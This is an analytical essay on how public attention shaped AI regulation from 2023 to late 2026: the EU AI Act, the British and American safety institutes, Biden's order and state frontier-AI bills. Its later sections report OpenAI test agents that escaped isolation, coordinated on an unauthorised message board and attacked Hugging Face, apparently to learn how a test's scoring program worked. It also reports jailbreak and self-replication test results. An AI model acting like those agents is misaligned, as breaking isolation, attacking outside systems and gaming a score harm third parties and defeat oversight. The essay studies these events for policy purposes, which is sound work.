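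Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, and at one point Parliament's negotiators walked out. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call this one of the most controversial parts of the negotiations, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

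Under the agreement, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers have only the copyright and summary duties, unless their model poses "systemic risk". The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers dangers that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, including serious effects on public health, security or society.

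According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate a model itself. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and intrusion.

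### What attention added, and what lobbyists removed

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), Uuk argues that ChatGPT did not reveal the gap in the Act but "made it politically impossible to ignore". He now heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and lobbied for these provisions. His author's note credits him with helping to shape them, so he has reasons to emphasise the early warnings and present the law as a success.

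But the early documents support his dates, and so does Corporate Europe Observatory, which had no stake in his institute's reputation. It reported that Parliament was debating general-purpose AI heavily from the summer of 2022.

Member governments were not ignoring the gap before ChatGPT, so "impossible to ignore" slightly exaggerates the change. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have said something about general-purpose systems, but it might have left the details to the Commission. Attention seems to have led legislators to write a separate set of duties into the law itself, with stricter ones for the most capable models. GPT-4 came out while Parliament was drafting its position, so better models may partly explain the stricter tier.

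Corporate Europe Observatory gives a more critical account, in which technology companies used their access to weaken the rules. It counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered from January to mid-October 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of them, or 67%, up from 56% in 2019–2022. The busiest month was March, when Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal. Senior Commission officials had 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society.

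The companies' position papers are more revealing than meeting counts, which measure access better than influence. Microsoft asked the negotiators to remove references to independent experts. Google and Microsoft both wanted to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Parliament dropped the proposal to treat chatbots as high-risk after the most intense month of lobbying.

The report concludes that large technology companies had mostly prevented the rules that foundation models needed. But it went to press before the December agreement, while it still looked as if France, Germany and Italy might block binding rules altogether. The final law kept the training summary and the duties for systemic-risk models. In 2026 the Commission asked companies how they used outside experts to test their models, so Microsoft also did not get everything it wanted.

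Uuk and Corporate Europe Observatory can both be largely right, since attention could have put the rules on the agenda while lobbying narrowed them. Attention also helped create the opposition to the rules. France was defending Mistral, an AI company founded in May 2023 that raised €105 million within four weeks. Investors probably would not have given a new company that much money so quickly without the excitement that followed ChatGPT.

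### Britain builds a testing institute

In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, but it gave no agency the job of measuring that risk. A month earlier, Jess Whittlestone, one of the Cambridge researchers who had written to the Commission, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems.

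The British government responded cautiously to the surge of attention at first, proposing in a March 2023 white paper to leave AI to existing regulators and avoid new laws. In April it announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, partly to make Britain more competitive and partly to make the models safe. The taskforce's focus on safety became much clearer in June, when Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.

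At the Bletchley summit in November, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government promised to keep its annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute has since put its budget at about £66 million a year. Congress allowed the institute's American counterpart up to $10 million for 2024.

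The British case fits Kingdon's account well. The government had acknowledged the problem and specialists had a proposal, but neither had led to an institution in the fourteen months before ChatGPT. Attention brought a prime minister's time and £100 million but no legal powers, and the institute still depended on companies' cooperation to test their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that several companies had not yet provided the early access that Sunak had announced at Bletchley.

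The institute's results are mostly about severe risks. In May 2024 it reported that all five language models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Several also answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described tests of more than 30 systems over two years. The best models completed about half of apprentice-level cyberattack tasks, up from around 10% in early 2024. On tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

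Its testers also found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tried. But the defences were improving. The time an expert needed to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

### Biden's order and its revocation

The American government was also working on AI before ChatGPT, but most of that work was closer to AI ethics. In October 2022 the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which covered discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which Congress had ordered in 2020. Nobody in government had a plan ready for supervising the training of the most powerful models.

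President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Using a law meant for national defence, he required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models, how they protected them and the results of their safety tests. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³. The order's definition of a dangerous model mentioned biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. Biden also told agencies to encourage companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers' orders.

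Much of the rest of the order concerned present harms. Attention also affected the order in odd ways. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI that summer and that it had given him many more reasons to worry.

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it within NIST. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested two new models before their release. One of them, OpenAI's o1, solved 45% of a set of cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model.

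President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement. The institute remained, although his administration later dropped "safety" from its name. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The institute also tested chatbot output by measuring how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party, although the administration had complained about safety officials policing speech.

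Biden used an executive order partly because Congress would not act. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, yet none became a comprehensive law. The problem had gained recognition, but legislators could not agree on a proposal. State legislatures had more success. Because an executive order does not need Congress's agreement, the next president can quickly revoke it.

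### What local officials thought

Hatz and colleagues also provide some of the best before-and-after evidence on politicians. They surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and asked another 504 the same questions in May and June 2023.

| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56 | 74 |
| Democrats | 75 | 84 |
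| Republicans | 43 | 68 |

The rise of 18 points is much too large to be sampling error. The mix of parties doesn't explain it either, because the 2023 sample was slightly more Republican, which should have lowered support. Republicans seem to have changed more than Democrats, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Support for specific policies did not change significantly. In 2023 the officials were no more supportive of bias audits for hiring software, for example, or of rules requiring AI systems to be safe, robust and fair. This is what Kingdon's account would predict if attention changed politics without changing people's view of the available proposals. But it is weak evidence that nothing changed. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, which left about 170 answers per policy each year, so the survey could easily have missed a shift of ten points.

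The officials' expectations of AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 also stayed about the same, but the share who expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

The two surveys sampled different people, so they cannot show that any individual official changed their mind. GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement had all appeared before the second survey ended, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out such other influences. Local officials also had no part in writing Biden's order. Most thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half felt too poorly informed to make them. The surveys are good evidence that regulation became more popular among politicians, but they don't show much about how this affected national policy.

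### Catastrophe or chatbots

Most of the measures governments introduced covered severe risks as well as more ordinary harms. If attention had pushed governments toward chatbot misbehaviour, their new rules would probably have concentrated on offensive, false or biased answers.

| Measure | Severe risks | Output and other present harms |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | Copyright policy and training summaries |
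| Bletchley summit and UK institute | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Some work on fraud, child abuse and emotional reliance on chatbots |
| Executive Order 14110 | Reports on very large models, checks on DNA orders | Discrimination, privacy, jobs, labels for synthetic content |
| US institute | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Political claims by Chinese models |

The EU became more concerned with catastrophe as the negotiations went on. In March 2023 Parliament's leading negotiators wanted to regulate ChatGPT because it wrote text without supervision. By December they had agreed on a category based on a model's most advanced capabilities. In July 2025 the Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models. The Code is more explicit about the risks, and developers who sign its safety chapter must examine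 those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Specialists probably deserve much of the credit for this. The public may have wanted action on ChatGPT, but it had no particular view on computing thresholds. Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the code, and many of those who knew most about general-purpose models had spent years worrying about severe risks.

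Governments still regulate what AI systems produce, and some of these rules carry larger fines than the rules on systemic risk. On 2 December 2026 the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum for breaking the rules on systemic risk is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. The ban protects people from a serious harm that is already happening, and nothing suggests that it took staff or money from work on severe risks.

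### What remains in late 2026

The British institute is still testing models under its new name. Biden's order has been revoked, and the American institute continues with a narrower purpose. The EU's rules are the most durable, because a later Commission cannot repeal on its own a law that Parliament and the member states have passed.

The EU AI Act's general-purpose duties are also further along than the rules that predate ChatGPT. They have applied since August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Act originally focused on high-risk uses such as hiring, and those rules are behind schedule. The duty to assess how some of these systems affect fundamental rights will not apply until December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

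The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office, which has more than 125 staff, is responsible for this work.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, probably on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate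 summaries of their training data. By number of companies, at least, the Commission's first use of its powers was mainly about copyright and transparency.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents soon made severe risks more urgent. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that the EU could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. On 6 November it sent them more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe.

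Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission had incomplete information, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, and it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). News coverage was therefore still helping to enforce the Act three years after it was agreed.

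The Act may not cover these incidents, because it has exemptions for research and the agents escaped while companies were testing them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model got out and affected the European market. If the companies challenge this reading and win, the law could fail to cover the kind of accident its drafters most feared, at least until a developer puts the model on sale.

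By early December the Commission had not fined anyone under the general-purpose rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

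## The costs of acting at the peak of attention

Governments wrote most of their AI rules before any AI agent had escaped a test and broken into another company's computers. Supporters of those rules had reason to hurry because they expected the public to lose interest. But campaigning for a law before the danger is visible can use up goodwill and give opponents a reason to organise. Whether hurrying was wise depends partly on how long public attention lasts and whether it comes back.

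### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how attention fades. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), he argued that public concern about most domestic problems goes through five stages, which reflect rising interest and then boredom more than changes in the problem itself.

1. Pre-problem: some experts are alarmed, but the public is not.
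2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: a dramatic event frightens people, and politicians promise that they can solve the problem quickly.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would require money and sacrifice, and that the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Smog, for example, comes from cars that people want to keep driving.
4. Gradual decline: some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that threatens them, and some get bored. Another problem takes over the headlines.
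5. Post-problem: interest revives occasionally, sometimes because the old problem becomes attached to a new one. The agencies created at the peak usually survive and keep having some effect.

The early stages fit AI fairly well. Specialists had worried for years before ChatGPT, and the first proposals set optimistic timelines. The signatories of the pause letter wanted six months to develop safety protocols, and OpenAI's Superalignment team gave itself four years to solve the core problems of alignment. Then the costs became clearer. Politicians began to talk about lost growth and competition with China, and millions of people came to rely on chatbots.

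Whether public interest then declined depends on the measure. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the share of American adults who had heard "a lot" about AI in each year since 2022. The table also includes two measures of worry, one from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and one from a question the polling company YouGov has asked several times.

| Year | Heard "a lot" about AI, Pew (%) | AI does more harm than good, Gallup (%) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race, YouGov (%) |
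|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26 | | |
| 2023 | 33 | 40 | 46 (April), 43 (November) |
| 2024 | 40 | | 36 (November–December) |
| 2025 | 47 | 31 | 37 (March), 43 (June) |
| 2026 | 48 | 39 | |

The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose until 2025 and then levelled off, though Pew changed the wording of its question slightly in 2026. Fear of catastrophe faded for a while. YouGov found that 46% were concerned about extinction in April 2023 and 43% that November (YouGov 2023). MarketingProfs reported that the figure was down to 36% by the end of 2024. In June 2025 it was back at 43% (YouGov 2025), a year before the incidents that caused the next wave of alarm.

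The decline was also visible in conversation. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) described how people had moved on from extinction to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Hungarian Conservative's *AI Fatigue* applied Downs's cycle to a 2025 survey of young Hungarians and Americans and suggested that they were already tired of the subject. But according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among American adults under 30 kept rising after it had levelled off among older people, and reached 55% in June 2026.

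AI also differs from Downs's examples in ways that make a revival more likely. He thought conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards, as with poverty. AI systems became much more capable after the public noticed them, so they could keep producing new reasons for alarm. Downs also thought the cycle mostly affected problems that hurt a minority, benefited someone powerful and were not exciting in themselves. AI has powerful beneficiaries, but it is also exciting. For example, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about a poll in October 2026 brought up *The Terminator*.

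AI risk also covers many issues. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted press reports into 14 themes, such as privacy, child safety and cyberattacks. The share of coverage grew for some themes and shrank for others, while some themes came and went. Interest in one danger can therefore collapse while interest in AI as a whole is still rising.

Downs's claim about surviving agencies matters most to anyone deciding whether to act at the peak of attention. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it with records of 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had one clear peak decade. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it. Some of that increase may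 reflect the general growth of government, and abolishing an agency also counted as activity. But the government more often replaced an agency with something similar than closed it outright. Roughly the same thing happened to the British and American AI safety institutes, which both continued under new names.

### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also worked on policy at the think tank KIRA, thought safety advocates had tried to get too much from the first period of public attention. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024), he reviewed two years of effort and found little that looked secure outside Britain. California's main safety bill had failed, President Biden's executive order was in danger, and the EU's AI Act was unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI.

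His first reason is that ChatGPT created an opportunity to legislate before AI systems could do most of what safety advocates feared, such as helping with a large cyberattack or escaping their users' control. Any law against those dangers had to regulate technology that did not exist yet. Leicht thought there was good evidence that the dangers were real, but doubted that this made 2023 the right time to legislate.

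To win support for restrictive rules, advocates had to make future dangers vivid. Policy organisations usually hedged, but short meetings and press coverage left out the hedges, and decision-makers remembered the frightening scenario. When it didn't soon come true, they had a reason to disbelieve the next warning. Leicht gave the example of AI-designed pathogens, a danger some policymakers thought was more urgent than it was. Advocates lost credibility when studies suggested that current models added little biological risk.

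Early laws also create burdens before they bring benefits. Companies have to fill in new forms immediately, but nobody notices if a law prevents a disaster in 2030. Leicht thought this made such laws unpopular, particularly when voters in Europe and America were already tired of bureaucracy.

The campaigns also gave safety advocates awkward allies. In Europe, advocates wanted rules for general-purpose models but ended up defending the whole AI Act, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the safety bill, which let opponents portray the campaign as self-interested resistance to AI. Leading developers favoured some of the proposed tests, so other critics accused the campaign of regulatory capture, meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

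Finally, the campaigns created lasting opposition. Leicht expected the people who had fought the California bill to fight the next one more effectively, because they already knew each other and had tested their arguments. He granted that the campaigns had raised awareness, but thought smaller AI accidents would have done so anyway.

Leicht would have put more effort into building institutions. Founding a government testing institute imposes few costs on companies, so it attracts less opposition than a law. The institute can hire experts and earn a reputation, and politicians may listen to it when the dangers become concrete. He thought such institutes were most vulnerable when governments tied them to more contentious measures, as Biden had done with the American one.

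He conceded that waiting for a better moment would be much harder to defend if AI went from fairly harmless to disastrous without a serious warning in between. He also conceded that advocates who believed 2023 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

### How well the argument has aged

Leicht was right about Biden's order, which President Trump revoked seven weeks later. But the American institute, an example of the alternative Leicht preferred, lost its name and part of its purpose within six months, although it had imposed no rules on anyone. A president who dislikes safety policy can redirect an institute more easily than he can repeal a law.

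His best example, that advocates had lost credibility by warning about biological weapons, also soon became less convincing. Less than six months after he wrote it, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone make such a weapon. The warnings may have damaged advocates' credibility in 2024, but the danger was closer than their critics thought.

The polling on extinction could reflect a loss of credibility between 2023 and 2024, but it fits boredom equally well. Any loss of credibility among the general public did not last. Leicht was writing about decision-makers, however, and nobody seems to have measured how much their trust in safety advocates changed.

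The evidence on politicisation is mixed. Soon after the Bing chatbot's threats in early 2023, a forum post called *AI scares and changing public beliefs* urged safety researchers to use such scares to explain their case, but warned that overconfidence and disrespect could divide the public by party, as had happened with climate change. A political divide did appear. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the post's account of the climate debate, half the public became more sceptical as the evidence grew. With AI, conservatives' concern hardly changed, and the divide came almost entirely from liberals becoming more worried.

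Leicht later argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the early successes had come from shaping politicians' first encounters with AI. His main example was Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with safety advocates. If he is right, part of the 2023 window was unique, because a prime minister forms a first impression of a technology only once. That would be a reason to have acted then, even if advocates used the window badly.

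### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The clearest test of Leicht's forecast about opposition came in American states. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047, the bill whose failure Leicht described. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Musk, Hinton and Bengio supported it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, and many investors and start-ups opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

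In his veto message, Newsom said that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of academics, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had criticised the bill, to study the subject.

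Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which drew on the group's report. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
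|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Regular outside audits | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No |

Illinois legislators later passed their own bill, SB 315. Leicht had expected the old opposition to return, and to be more effective, as soon as a state tried again. It returned but did not stop any of these bills. However, he had doubted only that "actually comprehensive" legislation would become more likely, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act is comprehensive.

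The narrower content explains much of the difference. SB 53 mostly requires large companies to publish and follow the kind of safety framework they had already promised to write, so complying takes little extra work. Anthropic endorsed the bill. New York is a useful comparison because the state, year and sponsors stayed the same while the content changed. The legislature first passed a stronger version of its bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul agreed to sign only after the maximums fell to $1 million and $3 million.

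The early campaign may still have helped, even though SB 53 was drafted more narrowly. Newsom set up the expert group because he needed something to offer after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 came out of the group's work. If nobody had pushed SB 1047, California might well have had no frontier AI law in 2025. Leicht could reply that if advocates had started with a disclosure bill in 2024, they would have passed it a year earlier and made fewer enemies. Both claims are plausible, and one state's history isn't enough evidence to decide between them.

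The concessions also had a drawback. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, though a separate provision covers some models that deceive their developers. The law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody was hurt and the agents were taking part in a test.

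### Money on both sides

The opposition changed its methods as well as its targets. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December, Trump revived the idea through an executive order against state AI laws.

That August, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fundraising group with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that had fought SB 1047. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to support AI-friendly candidates and light regulation. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator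 who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Bores lost. A single race can't show whether the group's advertising decided the result, but attacking a bill's sponsor may discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills.

Former members of Congress Brad Carson (a Democrat) and Chris Stewart (a Republican) founded Public First to support candidates who wanted AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's political arm in February 2026. The industry was therefore funding both sides, though it gave more to the side that opposed regulation.

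Leicht was right that an organised, well-funded opposition would outlive SB 1047, but acting early may not have created it. AI companies were raising enormous sums and had good reason to fear regulation whenever it came, and the cryptocurrency industry had already shown in 2024 that a large political fund could frighten candidates. SB 1047 probably brought the opposition together sooner and gave it practice.

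### The second surge

On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. METR, an independent testing organisation, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

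More than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

The largest burst of public attention came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. X counts views generously, and they don't show how many people saw a post, but the difference is still remarkable because Lichtenberg considers the messages essentially the same. Coxon's accusation became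 more alarming when Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with it. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

Lichtenberg gives two explanations for Coxon's reach, and neither relies much on the July attack. The first is that Americans were already angry about data centres. Opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. The second is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence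 that he was right.

A resignation set off the 2026 peak in attention, two months after the attack, so it would be too simple to say that attention followed a product in 2023 and an incident in 2026. But incidents probably made the public more ready to believe Coxon and gave his colleagues something concrete to point to. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most Americans worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and that even more worried about people using it to harm others.

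Downs's remark that an old problem can attach itself to a new one fits the data-centre dispute. Leicht had warned about this kind of alliance, and he later accused the field of "summoning spirits it cannot control" in the subtitle of *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. Someone who opposes a data centre because of noise may lose interest if the company builds it elsewhere. Still, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and none of the state safety laws has slowed AI development on a comparable scale.

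### What people asked for in 2026

Many of the demands were familiar from the 2023 pause letter, which had called for a slowdown, outside audits and new regulators. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreement between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too.

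The new demands focused more on what happens inside companies before they release anything. ChatGPT was a product, so the debate that followed was partly about labelling its output and disclosing its training data. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a label on a finished product would not have helped, though evaluators working inside the company might have.

Most of the public wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (full results in Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Politico poll found that 48% supported a pause and 31% opposed one (The Blaze, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026).

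The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes another October poll, in which hacking by AI was the top concern. 73% saw a high risk of it, compared with 65% for job losses and 33% for extinction. The attacks on real companies may explain why hacking ranked so high, but no earlier poll with the same questions is available for comparison.

Worry about AI does not always become political pressure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of that group ranked AI among their two most important issues. The poll finished in early June, before the Hugging Face attack, so that share may have grown since.

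The federal government's response was weaker than in 2023. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described promises of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Biden's order had required companies to report their safety tests, although no AI agent had yet attacked anyone when he signed it. A real incident should have made binding rules easier to obtain, but it didn't. Trump had called the warnings a "hoax", and his views seem to have mattered more than whether the public was reacting to a product or an attack.

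European officials were able to do more because they already had a law under which they could question OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents.

### Early or mistaken

The people who issued warnings in 2023 made several claims, some of which have held up better than others. They were right that AI systems might learn to deceive people, evade restrictions and attack computers. The Hugging Face attack even fits an old worry about alignment, that systems trained to score well will pursue the score in ways nobody wanted. But the agents' focus on a scoring program is very different from a goal of taking over the world.

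The pause letter's remedy looks worse than its diagnosis. A six-month pause from March 2023 would have ended nearly three years before the attack. It could have helped only if companies had used the time to agree on lasting protocols, which is doubtful given their later willingness to weaken voluntary promises. The claim about extinction remains unresolved. No accident so far has come close to causing extinction, and the fact that it hasn't happened is little evidence either way, since few of the signatories said it would happen by 2026.

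On the whole, the warnings about dangerous capabilities look early. Leicht thinks being early was itself the mistake, and the events of 2026 partly support him. As he had assumed, serious but limited accidents came before any catastrophe, and they revived public concern without help from the 2023 campaigns. But some advocates think even this new opportunity to act will be short. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that campaigns on AI, argues that policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks and that a catastrophe may be only a few years away. Its writer admits a professional interest in that conclusion.

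Leicht also gives too little weight to how long laws take. The Commission could not enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models until 32 months after negotiators agreed on them. If the EU had waited for the Hugging Face attack, enforcement at the same pace would not have begun until March 2029, even if negotiators had agreed on the same rules in the month of the attack.
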